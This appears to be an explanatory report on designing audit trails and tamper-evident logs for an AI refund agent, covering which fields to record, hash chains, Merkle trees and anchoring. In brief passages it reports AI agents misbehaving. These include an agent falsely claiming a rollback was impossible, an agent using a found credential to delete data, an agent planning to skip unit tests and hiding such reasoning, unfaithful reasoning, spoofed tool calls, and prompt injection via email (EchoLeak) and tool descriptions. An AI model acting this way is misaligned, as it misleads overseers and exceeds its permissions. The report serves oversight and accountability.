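This retailer would save more by detecting failures sooner than by stopping them faster. With an evenly spread cap, cutting detection time from three hours to 30 minutes saves $18,750 per incident, while cutting the time to stop from 30 minutes to 5 saves about $3,100.

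Teams need to test recovery separately. AWS recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter. Lemkin initially believed the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible, and Crane spent more than a day not knowing what his hosting company could restore. The retailer should restore a backup of its order database on a separate system, measure how long this takes, and count how many recent orders are missing.

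## What the audit trail must record

In December, an auditor picks one $40 kettle refund out of the September accounts and asks the retailer to explain it. The accounts show an amount, a date and an order number. The auditor has eight more questions, which the retailer can answer only if its software recorded the relevant facts in September.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The customer's account, how they logged in, their message and the time |
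| Which agent acted, and under whose authority? | The agent's identifier and release, the credential it used, and the person who authorized that release to pay refunds |
| What configuration was in force? | Model snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model), system prompt version, settings, tool definitions |
| What was the model shown? | The complete input to each model call, as the harness sent it |
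| What did the model return? | The complete output, before the harness parsed or filtered it |
| Which tool calls ran? | Tool name, arguments, and result or error, including calls that failed |
| What allowed them? | The rule, its version and the values it compared, or the employee who approved |
| What changed in the world? | The order and the payment before and after |

A team can record something for every row and still be unable to answer the auditor, because the record is too coarse.

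### The model's input and configuration

The harness assembles the model's input from several sources and may alter what it collects. Suppose the policy search returns five passages and the harness drops the last two, including the one with the 30-day rule, to save space. The search log lists all five, so an investigator would assume that the model's input included the rule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a coding agent fails to correct a bug because it doesn't observe all the error messages in the terminal. The paper recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsers, so that an investigator can find the one that went wrong.

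The audit trail must record the version of each retrieved document as well as its name. If an employee edits the returns page, the page may keep the same identifier in the search index. A reviewer who sees that the model received "returns-page" then can't tell whether it received the old rule or the new one. The harness should store either the text or a version number that identifies an archived copy.

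Tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and which arguments it takes, are easy to overlook. The model receives them as text along with everything else, so an engineer who rewords the refund tool's description changes the model's instructions, even if the system prompt stays the same. Ezell and colleagues also warn that an attacker can hide instructions in the description of a seemingly harmless tool.

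The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, a number that makes the random choices more repeatable. To rerun a step, an investigator needs both settings and the exact model. The harness should therefore record the model name it requested and the name returned with the response, because the retailer may request a general name and receive a dated version, and next month the same general name may return a newer one.

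The harness should save the model's output before processing it. If the model generates "40.00" and a faulty parser turns this into 4000, a record of the payment request alone would make the error look like the model's.

### Tool calls, permissions and results

The audit trail must record failed calls because they explain behavior that otherwise looks arbitrary. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits the lookup service's rate limit and gives generic advice instead. If the harness logged only successful calls, it would look to an investigator as if the agent hadn't tried to look up the order history.

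When code allows a refund, the record should contain the result of each check and the values the code compared. A date check can pass because the item arrived six days ago, or because the delivery date was blank and the code treated a blank as recent. The stored value also shows which date the check used if someone later corrects the delivery date in the order database.

A tool's reply doesn't prove what changed in the world. For example, a payment service may accept a refund that the customer's bank rejects two days later. Ezell and colleagues advise developers to record details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. For a refund, these include the amount already refunded on the item, the service's transaction number and the eventual settlement. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

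The harness should also record attempts that a limit blocked. Twenty rejected refunds in ten minutes cost the retailer nothing, but they may be the first sign of an outdated policy page.

### Releases, evaluations, approvals and waivers

The records of a single conversation can't show why the agent was allowed to pay refunds, because someone made that decision weeks earlier. The audit trail also needs lifecycle events, which record changes to the system and decisions about it. Each conversation then needs only a link to the release that served it.

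Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, with a person and a time attached to every change. An incident with xAI's chatbot Grok shows why prompts should be versioned. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. To understand how such an edit reached the public, an outsider needs to know who made it, who approved it and when.

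A release record for the refund agent would contain:

- the model, where the retailer obtained it, and any license terms that restrict its use
- the versions of the prompt, the policy index, the tool definitions and the refund rules
- the intended and excluded uses
- the employee who owns the system in production
- the evaluations that the team ran, with their scope and results
- the approval, with a name, a reason and any conditions

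The audit trail should record what each evaluation covered as well as the score. If the team tested 500 past conversations and none involved a gift, a score of 99.6 percent doesn't measure how well the system handles refunds for gifts. When one of those refunds goes wrong, the record shows that nobody had tested the case. The evaluation should also cover the exact combination of changes that the team releases. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together.

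The audit trail must record when each waiver ends. If a manager raises the payment cap from $7,500 to $12,000 an hour for the week after Christmas, the record should include the manager's name, the reason, both figures and the time the old cap returns. Without the end date, an investigator who finds the $12,000 cap still in place in March can't tell whether someone meant to keep it or forgot to lower it.

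Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic whose AI assistant drafts visit summaries for doctors. Some patients' recommended follow-up after abnormal test results is delayed, and the clinic has to find out whether the drafts contributed. It needs several kinds of evidence, including how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits and what risk assessment was done when use expanded beyond a small group of early users. The refunds desk should keep the same kind of evidence. An approval record that shows how long the employee had the case open and whether they changed anything is much more informative than one with only a name and the word "approved".

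### One refund as linked records

The kettle conversation might produce the records below. For brevity, the table omits six of the eight model calls and two of the five tool calls.

| Record | Linked to | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-41 | L-40 | Release, September 1 | Model snapshot, prompt 17, tool definitions 6, refund rules 4, evaluation E-88; T. Brandt, head of customer service, authorizes refunds up to $100 without review |
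| R-1 | L-41 | Request, September 14, 10:02:11 | Customer 5518, logged in with a password; full message about a cracked kettle |
| R-2 | R-1 | Model call | Full input and settings; model name requested and returned; output asks for the returns policy and the order |
| R-3 | R-2 | Tool call: policy search | Search terms; text of the returns page, version 9 |
| R-4 | R-2 | Tool call: order lookup | Order 70412, item 1, kettle, $40, delivered September 8, nothing refunded |
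| R-5 | R-3, R-4 | Model call | Full input and settings; output asks to refund $40 for item 1 |
| R-6 | R-5 | Check by the payment service | Rules 4: delivered 6 days ago, limit 30; amount equals price; below $100; $4,120 of $7,500 paid in the past hour; allowed |
| R-7 | R-6 | Tool call: payment | Credential, key 70412-1, $40; accepted as transaction 993207 |
| R-8 | R-7 | Change | Amount refunded on item 1 goes from $0 to $40; bank confirms on September 16 |

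The links lead from the transaction number back to the request, the policy text and Brandt's authorization. Each record points to the step that caused it, which may not be the step that ran just before it. R-3 and R-4 both come from R-2 and could have run in either order. A team can also connect the records with a hash chain to make later changes detectable.

R-6 and R-7 are separate because the harness could crash between them. If the trail contains an authorization but no payment record, the retailer knows it allowed a refund that may not have gone through, and can look up key 70412-1 at the payment service. If the harness wrote only one record, after the payment, a crash before that write would leave no trace of the attempt.

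Removing one field at a time shows what each is for.

| Missing field | Question the retailer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Customer's account and login | Did the buyer ask for this refund, or did someone else who knew the order number? |
| Link to the release | Who allowed the agent to pay without an employee's approval? |
| Model name returned | Did the provider report serving the model that the retailer had tested? |
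| Prompt version | Had this week's prompt edit reached this conversation? |
| Text of the returns page | Did the model have the current rule in its input, or an old one? |
| Model's unprocessed output | Did the model generate the wrong amount, or did the harness misread it? |
| Payment key | Were two identical payments one repeated request or two separate ones? |
| Values that the check compared | Did the date check pass on a real date or on a blank? |
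| Links between records | Which conversation led to this payment? |
| Order and payment afterward | Did the customer receive the money? |

An investigator can sometimes recover a missing field from other records. The system prompt's version, for example, can be identified from the full input, which contains the prompt. But without a version field, finding every conversation that used prompt 17 would mean searching 80,000 stored inputs for each day instead of filtering one column. An investigator may also be able to infer which release served a conversation from its time, unless the retailer was rolling out the new release gradually and some servers were still running the old one.

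Missing links between payments and conversations are harder to replace. The agent pays about 125 refunds an hour, so an investigator trying to match a payment to a conversation by time would find around ten candidates in any five-minute window, several probably for similar amounts.

### Shared accounts and delegation

A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Teams often let several programs share one because it is less work to set up. Suppose the refund agent, a nightly accounting job and an engineer's repair script all use an account called "refunds-prod". The payment service then records the same name for every payment they send, so an investigator can't tell from its log which program sent a particular payment.

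Each agent should have its own account. If the temporary credential for each conversation contains the conversation number, the payment service can write that number into its own log without relying on the harness to report it. The retailer then has two records of who requested the refund, written by different systems.

Even if every credential is unique, the audit trail shows only which one the caller used, and the caller may not be its owner. At PocketOS, tracing the token would have led to Crane, who had never asked for a deletion. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent gained access to each tool, for example by using the user's or developer's credentials or by creating its own account. The PocketOS case would need another category for credentials that an agent finds while working.

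The audit trail should also record the person who asks separately from the person who authorizes. The kettle customer asked for a refund but could not approve one, while Brandt approved a class of refunds without knowing about this kettle. A single "user" field might contain the customer, Brandt or the service account, depending on which engineer wrote the code.

Identity becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. For example, the refund agent might send a customer's photo to a second agent that judges whether the damage is real. The delegation record should contain the second agent's identifier and release, the exact task text, the permissions granted, any deadline, and the number that identifies the second agent's own records. The second agent only needs permission to view that photo. If it receives the refund agent's full credential instead, it can also request payments,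 and those requests would appear under the refund agent's name.

Every agent that delegates the task further should pass on the conversation number and the customer's identity. Otherwise an investigator has to trace the task back one agent at a time and can't get past a missing record. Tracing is harder when another company runs the second agent, such as a parcel carrier whose software handles damage claims. The retailer can record what it sent and received, but the carrier holds the rest. Ojewale and colleagues argue that audit trails should work with partial information because no organization controls the whole chain. They propose shared identifiers that let each company's records refer to the others'.

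### Three logging formats

Teams can take field names from three formats that cover parts of this list, though none was a finished standard when last documented.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for model calls and tool calls. Each call is recorded as a span, which is one timed operation within a trace. The conventions are marked "Development", so names may still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has since moved them to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor, says that version is also still in development.

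Tools that follow these conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this text is often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. A retailer that keeps these defaults would know that the model ran at 10:02, how many tokens (word fragments) it processed and whether an error occurred, but would have no record of the policy text or the amount requested. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. It also advises calling the upload code even for traces the team doesn't keep, so a team that keeps one trace in ten can still save the content of every conversation.

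*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for auditors. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The front page gives the intended status as "Standards Track", but this reflects Sharif's aim. The IETF's status page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual draft with no assigned stream and no responsible area director. The August version expires on February 19, 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

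Sharif requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a record must precede any payment, and a second one gives the result. This is the same idea as R-6 and R-7, but the "outcome" field means something different in each record. "Success" before a payment means the system allowed it, and "success" afterward means it went through. Counting refunds by that word alone would give 6,000 a day instead of 3,000.

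The draft also has gaps that matter in the kettle case. Recording the model's name is optional. Records must not contain raw inputs or outputs, only their hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a text produced later is the original, but cannot recover the returns page from it. Sharif allows teams to keep the raw data in a separate system linked by record number, and an investigator would need that system for almost every question about what the model was shown. Delegation records name the agent that receives the task but have no field for the person on whose behalf it acts. Sharif recommends identifying an employee who overrides the agent by pseudonym or role rather than real name, so the retailer must keep a list that matches these to real names.

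ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) is the draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Voting ran from November 18, 2025 to February 10, 2026. By June, the standard had reached the final draft stage but was not yet final, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Sharif's draft wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes. The contents list in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, shows that the draft is organized around triggers, the events that cause the system to write a log entry. These include software errors, outlying inputs, suspected attacks, user requests and their results, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift and human oversight. Other chapters cover required and recommended information, storage, and access by third parties.

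A trigger such as "input outside the domain" works only if someone has defined the domain. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard as designed for use with a risk management system. VDE, a German engineering association, says a related European draft requires risk management activities to identify the appropriate events. A team that hasn't written down its operating conditions and failure criteria would have little to base its triggers on.

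Ezell and colleagues list what developers and deployers should retain for an investigation, and their list is useful for judging the two formats that define individual fields.

| Information to retain | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model inputs and outputs | Opt-in, off by default | Optional hashes; raw text must be kept elsewhere |
| Exact model version | Separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded | Optional |
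| Temperature and seed | Temperature recommended; seed required if the request has one | No separate fields; a hash of the configuration, recommended at the start of a session |
| Tool definitions | Opt-in; advises against recording them by default | Names of enabled tools recommended; tool version optional |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Hashes required |
| How the agent gained access | No field on model or tool spans | Optional, type of credential only |
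| Tool's state before and after | No field on model or tool spans | No dedicated field |

The paper's list is a proposal based on practice in fields such as aviation, not a tested minimum. The paper illustrates it with EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe the flaw but don't establish whether the system failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. According to the paper, investigating further would require the email as the system processed it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, any reasoning text, and the change logs for Microsoft's defenses.

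Ezell and colleagues distinguish this material from the incident report, which can contain a redacted version of it. They also suggest keeping complete logs longer for agents that handle money or users' accounts, even before anything has gone wrong. This would include the refund agent.

The retailer's most practical choice is probably to use OpenTelemetry's names for model and tool calls, turn on content capture and store that content separately, and add its own records for checks, approvals, releases and changes to orders. It can also write a record before each payment, as in Sharif's draft, without adopting the draft's whole format.

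### What the provider keeps to itself

Part of a model call runs on the provider's servers, where the retailer can't record it. Many current models generate reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer, but providers may withhold this text or return only a summary. The harness should store what it receives and label it as full reasoning or a summary, since a summary omits steps and may reword the rest. If the provider's token count includes hidden reasoning, the count shows roughly how much there was.

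The provider may also change how it serves a model without changing the model's name. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in 2025, the model name in the response was probably unchanged, so a customer could not have used its records to tell affected calls from normal ones. Requesting a fixed snapshot protects the retailer from planned upgrades but not from this kind of fault.

Routing can also make it unclear which model answered, because a company may buy access through an intermediary that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or available. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider name may differ from the actual provider, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies. Recording the name of the responding model helps, but the outside service supplies that name, and the retailer usually can't verify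 it.

A retailer can make up for part of this with little effort by saving the identifier that the provider attaches to each response. If the provider kept its own logs, its staff can use the identifier to find the call. The retailer could also ask in its contract for access to the provider's change logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep these logs for every new model version and make them available to investigators.

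The second is to run the same 50 test conversations every day, with a simulated payment service, and store the results as evaluation records. If results dropped suddenly while the retailer's own configuration stayed the same, that would be good evidence of a change at the provider and would show when it happened. The tests would often miss small faults. A fault that randomly affected 0.8 percent of model calls would reach about three of the 50 conversations and might not change the outcome of any.

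### Whether to store reasoning text

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping reasoning text because it can contain false assumptions or plans that don't appear in the final output. In one evaluation by Baker and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI agent's reasoning text showed that it planned to cheat by skipping unit tests, which check whether code works. An investigator who had only the finished code might have taken much longer to find the problem.

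The refund agent's reasoning could be just as useful. If the text before a late refund includes "the customer has 60 days", the investigator has a reason to check the policy text in that call's input first. This saves time even if the reasoning is misleading, because the investigator can see whether the stored input contains a 60-day rule.

The argument against relying on the model's reasoning text is that it may not describe what produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023). Researchers can test it by adding something to the input that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) did this with hints in multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek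 R1's about 39 percent. Both models are old, and quiz questions differ from refunds, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over. But the experiment does show that an explanation can be fluent and look complete while omitting a cause of the answer.

Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found that when developers strongly penalize a model for reasoning about cheating, the model may learn to hide the behavior. Reasoning text that shows no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that there was none, especially if the provider doesn't disclose how it trained the model.

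Reasoning text from the time of the action is still better evidence than an explanation generated afterward, like the one Crane got from his agent. If the retailer asks the agent in December why it paid for the kettle, the agent will generate new text about the earlier payment, so the retailer should file the reply under December.

Reasoning text can also repeat a customer's name, address or medical details, which adds to the sensitive data the retailer must protect. Sharif's format records only an optional hash of the text, which limits the exposure, but the hash is no use to an investigator unless the retailer has stored the text elsewhere. The format also has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered, but it does not specify how to measure either. If the harness fills them in by prompting the model, the numbers are the model's own account of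 its reasoning, just as the text is.

On balance, the retailer should keep the reasoning text for refunds, store it with the other sensitive content and restrict who can open it. The incident form should have separate fields for "reasoning text suggests" and "cause". The investigator should fill in "cause" only from evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation, such as a stored policy page or a repeated run in which correcting the page changes the result.

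## Making the record complete and tamper-evident

In December, the auditor finds a $40 payment from September with no conversation attached to it. The software may have failed to write the records, someone may have deleted them, or the payment may have come from a different program. To tell these apart, the auditor needs an audit trail with three properties. It is complete if nothing is missing, authentic if each record comes from the person or program it names, and unaltered if nobody has changed it since. (Deleting a record alters the trail and also makes it incomplete.)

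An audit trail can be authentic and unaltered but still incomplete, and a check for alterations won't detect events that were never recorded. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large service behind its developer platform into smaller ones, and one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish audit events. The fault affected 18 types of event, such as creating an access key or adding a user. No alarm went off, because an unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring and no alert was set up for a drop in event volume. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers on February 19, 2026, and stopped the losses that day. It could reconstruct some events from other databases, but couldn't tell who had performed them, because it hadn't stored that anywhere else.

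### Who should write the record

Four parts of the refund system could each supply a record of the kettle payment.

| Source of the record | What it can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in text about its own actions | A readable summary | Anything the text omits or gets wrong |
| The harness | The full model input, the raw output and every tool call it runs | Actions outside the harness, and some of its own bugs |
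| A gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools | Every request and reply that passes through it, including blocked requests | The model's input, and requests that take another route |
| The called system, here the payment service | Every payment, whichever program requested it | The reason for the payment |

The model's own account shouldn't count as evidence of what happened, as the Replit case showed. The harness has to record the model calls, because no other part of the retailer's system has the complete input. But an investigator may suspect the harness itself, so it shouldn't be the only record of payments. A transcript can also show a different command from the one that ran. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside AI evaluators, some transcripts of OpenAI's agents contained spoofed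 tool calls of this kind.

Sharif defines five trust levels by how well others can verify an agent's identity, and he allows agents to write their own records at the lowest two. From the third level up, he recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, sign records with its own key. He argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but if the same engineers run both the agent and the gateway, they might want to hide an embarrassing refund in either one's records.

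A gateway also can't guarantee a complete record if the agent can bypass it. The PocketOS agent contacted the hosting company's API directly, so a gateway in front of its approved tools would not have recorded that call. The retailer should configure the payment service to accept refund requests only from the gateway.

Comparing two independent records reveals gaps that neither shows alone. Suppose the payment service lists 3,004 refunds for Tuesday and the gateway lists 3,000. Either four refunds bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to record them. The retailer should match individual refunds by key, such as 70412-1 for the kettle, because the totals would still agree if the gateway missed one refund and recorded another twice.

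Two copies of the same record are not independent in this sense. Sharif recommends keeping one store for everyday searches and a second, append-only store, which accepts new records but doesn't allow changes. Someone other than the agent's operator should run the second store, and the company should compare the two regularly, for instance hourly or daily. The comparison would catch an edit to either store, but not a record that the harness never sent, because both stores would lack it.

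### Intent records and outcome records

An intent record describes what the system is about to do, and an outcome record describes what happened. In the kettle conversation, R-6 authorized the payment and R-7 recorded its acceptance. An investigator who compares both with the payment service's own list can distinguish several kinds of failure:

| Intent record | Outcome record | Payment at the service | Likely explanation |
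|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal refund |
| Yes | No | Yes | The harness crashed after requesting the payment |
| Yes | No | No | The harness crashed before the payment, or the request got lost |
| No | No | Yes | Another program paid, or recording failed |
| Yes | Yes, "success" | No | The outcome record is false, or the service lost the payment |

This works only if the harness waits for the store to confirm the intent record before requesting the payment. If the store is down, refunds should wait too, so recording is another check that should fail closed. A policy search changes nothing, so the harness could reasonably run it anyway and send the record later.

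When a system refuses an action or passes it to a person, Sharif requires a record written before the action would take place. A refusal logged only afterward doesn't show that anything stopped the action. The recording software itself labels each record as written before or after the action, so a timestamp from an outside service is better evidence of when the record existed.

### Hash chains

Sharif's format uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns a text of any length into a 32-byte code. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record contains the code of the record before it, so its own code depends on every earlier record.

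In a toy version of this scheme, each record's code is the last three digits of the sum of 7 times the previous record's code and 13 times the refund in dollars. The first record uses 000 as the previous code.

| Record | Original | Second refund changed | Changed and recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40, code 520 | $40, code 520 | $40, code 520 |
| 2 | $90, contains 520, code 810 | $30, contains 520, code 030 | $30, contains 520, code 030 |
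| 3 | $25, contains 810, code 995 | $25, still contains 810 | $25, contains 030, code 535 |

If someone changes the second refund from $90 to $30, its code becomes 030. The third record still contains the old code, 810, so an auditor who recalculates the codes finds a mismatch. But the person who made the change can also update the third record and recalculate its code, so the records match again. The last code is then 535 instead of 995, which an auditor can detect only with a separate note of the 995.

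The toy rule is useless in practice because changing the second refund to $1,090 leaves its code at 810. SHA-256 avoids this problem because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code. The software also has to write each record in exactly one way, because "$40" and "$40.00" are the same refund but produce different codes. Sharif's format therefore requires a standard arrangement of the text before hashing.

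A chain doesn't show whether records have been deleted from its end. If someone deletes the third record, the first two still fit together. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that gives the number of records. But anyone who can delete the last payment can also delete the closing record, and the session then looks as if the agent crashed. His draft suggests that monitoring software add a substitute closing record to such sessions. The retailer should first check whether the payment service lists any payments from those sessions.

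Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine computes the next key from the current one, which it then erases. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday therefore can't find the key needed to forge Monday's entries, but can write false entries from then on. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) accepts the same limit for records of AI agents.

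### Merkle trees

Suppose the retailer gave its auditor the last code of each day's chain in September. To prove in December that one day's log included the kettle payment, the retailer would have to hand over every later record from that day, including many about other customers. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller.

With eight records, the software hashes each record, then hashes the codes in pairs to get four codes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get a single code called the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the retailer supplies the record and three codes: the code of record 4, the combined code of records 1 and 2, and the combined code of records 5 to 8. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root received in September. The auditor never sees the text of the other seven records.

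Each additional level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Seventeen levels can hold 2¹⁷, or 131,072, records, which is enough for the refund agent's 130,000 daily records. The proof for any one record therefore takes 17 codes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. If traffic doubled, each proof would need 18 codes.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) applied such trees to logs. Their design also supports a compact proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. As with a chain, though, whoever controls the log can build a new tree from altered records, so the auditor must have the original root.

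### Signatures, anchoring and write-once storage

A digital signature shows which key signed a record. The gateway signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An engineer who later edits the record can't produce a valid signature without the private key. However, the engineer could delete the whole record without leaving an invalid signature. Sharif puts the signing time at about 1 to 2 milliseconds per record, or at most about four minutes of computing a day for the refund agent.

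Anchoring means giving the latest code or root to someone outside the company's control, so that a recalculated log no longer matches the copy that person holds. The retailer could email the day's root to its auditor every night. It could also use a timestamping authority, which signs a code together with the time, or a transparency log, a public list that supports proofs of what it contains. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs.

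An anchor doesn't protect records written after it. With nightly emails, someone could change up to a day's records before the next root goes out. The anchor also contains none of the original text, so if the retailer loses its September records and has no copy, the auditor can prove that a log existed but can't read it.

Anchoring does help detect when a company keeps two versions of its log. The retailer could show one version to the auditor and another to a customer who disputes a refund, and both would pass every internal check. But at most one version can match a root that the auditor and the customer can both look up.

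Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a date the company sets, so it preserves records, whereas a hash chain only shows that one is gone. This protection depends on who can change the storage settings or close the account.

| Mechanism | Property it mainly protects | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and outcome records | Complete | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| Comparing two independent records | Complete | Omissions that affect both |
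| Signature | Authentic | Deletion of whole records, or use of a stolen key |
| Hash chain | Unaltered | Recalculation of the whole chain, or deletion of its end |
| Merkle tree | Unaltered | Replacement of the whole tree, if no outsider has the root |
| External anchor | Unaltered | Changes to records since the last anchor, or loss of the text |
| Write-once storage | Unaltered | Loss or alteration before a record reaches the storage |

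A false entry can pass all the tests for alteration. If the harness records that the kettle arrived on September 8 when it arrived in July, the signature, chain and anchor confirm only that the harness wrote that entry. Comparing the entry with the parcel carrier's records could reveal the mistake.

### Two systems from 2026

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that keeps a single hash chain. Each event links to the events it depended on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its source documents. Agent Flight Recorder also uses a hash chain, but it groups events into batches of, say, 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and anchors a code for each batch on a blockchain. Each code also depends on the previous batch's code, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break. The system stores the content of events separately and can encrypt it, so a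 company can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the other 97.

Neither system adds much delay:

| System | Time per event without protection | Time per event with protection |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 0.24 microseconds | 22.42 microseconds |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |

The rows aren't comparable, because Nakrani's baseline only adds an item to a list in memory, while the other baseline also formats the record. For a typical event, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to plain logging. They report the increase as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but their detailed results show that those figures are totals. About one event in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign an anchor. For the refund agent, the total is a little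 over 40 seconds of computing and about 31 megabytes a day. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real programming agents and found a median increase of about 14 microseconds.

The researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At those prices, anchoring the refund agent's records would cost about $3 a day on the secondary network or $9,000 on the main one. Each anchor would cover a little over a minute of average traffic. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees and the price of the currency, so actual costs could differ considerably.

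Nakrani ran 2,000 trials, split equally among edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and the library detected every change. That result doesn't extend to someone who recalculates the chain, which Nakrani acknowledges the library can't detect on its own. Nakrani also doesn't say whether any trial deleted only the final event.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this case by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, including the last. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the final event both times. With Merkle trees, the system caught all of them. But 10,000 is an exact multiple of the batch size, so the last event in the test belonged to a finished batch. In a running system, up to 99 of the most recent events would be in an unfinished batch without that protection. Only the version with anchoring detected a second,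 competing history.

Most of the workloads were synthetic, and the researchers didn't compare blockchain anchoring with signed summaries or timestamping services. They also state that completeness is not a goal, since the recorder can't capture actions that bypass it. Running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it is running, would make it harder to bypass, but they leave this for future work.

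### How much protection a company needs

Many companies could reasonably settle for separate storage with strict access controls. The harness could add records but not change or delete them, and a department that doesn't run the agent would administer the store. This protects against the most obvious risks, such as a careless engineer, a faulty cleanup script or an agent with overly broad permissions. Cryptographic systems need keys, a fixed record format and someone to run the verification. They also can't protect events that never reach the log, which is how OpenAI lost its audit data.

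Cryptographic proof is most useful when the company has a reason to rewrite the record. If a customer sues over a refund, access controls show only that the retailer's administrators were supposed to leave the log alone. An anchored root lets the customer's expert check whether the log has changed since the root was anchored, without trusting the administrators. The company has to start anchoring early, because an anchor from December can't prove what the log contained in September.

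Even Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built the blockchain system, say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. Neither their paper nor Nakrani's reports how often companies tamper with agent logs, so a company can't easily weigh the cost of these measures against the losses they would prevent.

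The retailer should start with separate write-once storage because it prevents the most likely losses. A hash chain and a nightly email to the auditor take so little work that they are probably worth adding. The retailer doesn't need a blockchain, since it and the auditor already know whom they trust. If its agent starts exchanging damage claims with a parcel carrier's agent, the two companies should agree on a timestamping service before their first dispute.

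Somebody also has to check the chain. Nakrani's software verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds, so the retailer could verify each day's records every night. Once a month, an employee should alter a record in a copy of the log to confirm that the verification reports the change.

### Testing for missing records

Companies often discover gaps only when they need the records. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 percent of the agents' activity logs. But METR, the primary source, reports only that its data covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity, and it attributes the gap partly to system resets and transcripts that ended early. METR estimated its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. A retailer can run similar checks before an incident.

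The simplest way to detect missing records is to look for gaps in sequence numbers. If a payment gateway numbers its records and the log store receives 41,207 followed by 41,209, record 41,208 is missing. The gateway must assign the number before it sends the record, because numbers assigned on receipt would never show a gap. Each program needs its own counter, which must continue from the last number after a restart.

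Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that never got a number, or records missing after the last one in the store. To catch the second problem, the gateway can send a short message every five minutes with the latest number it has used. If the message contains 41,215 and the store ends at 41,209, six records are missing. If no message arrives, the gateway may have stopped.

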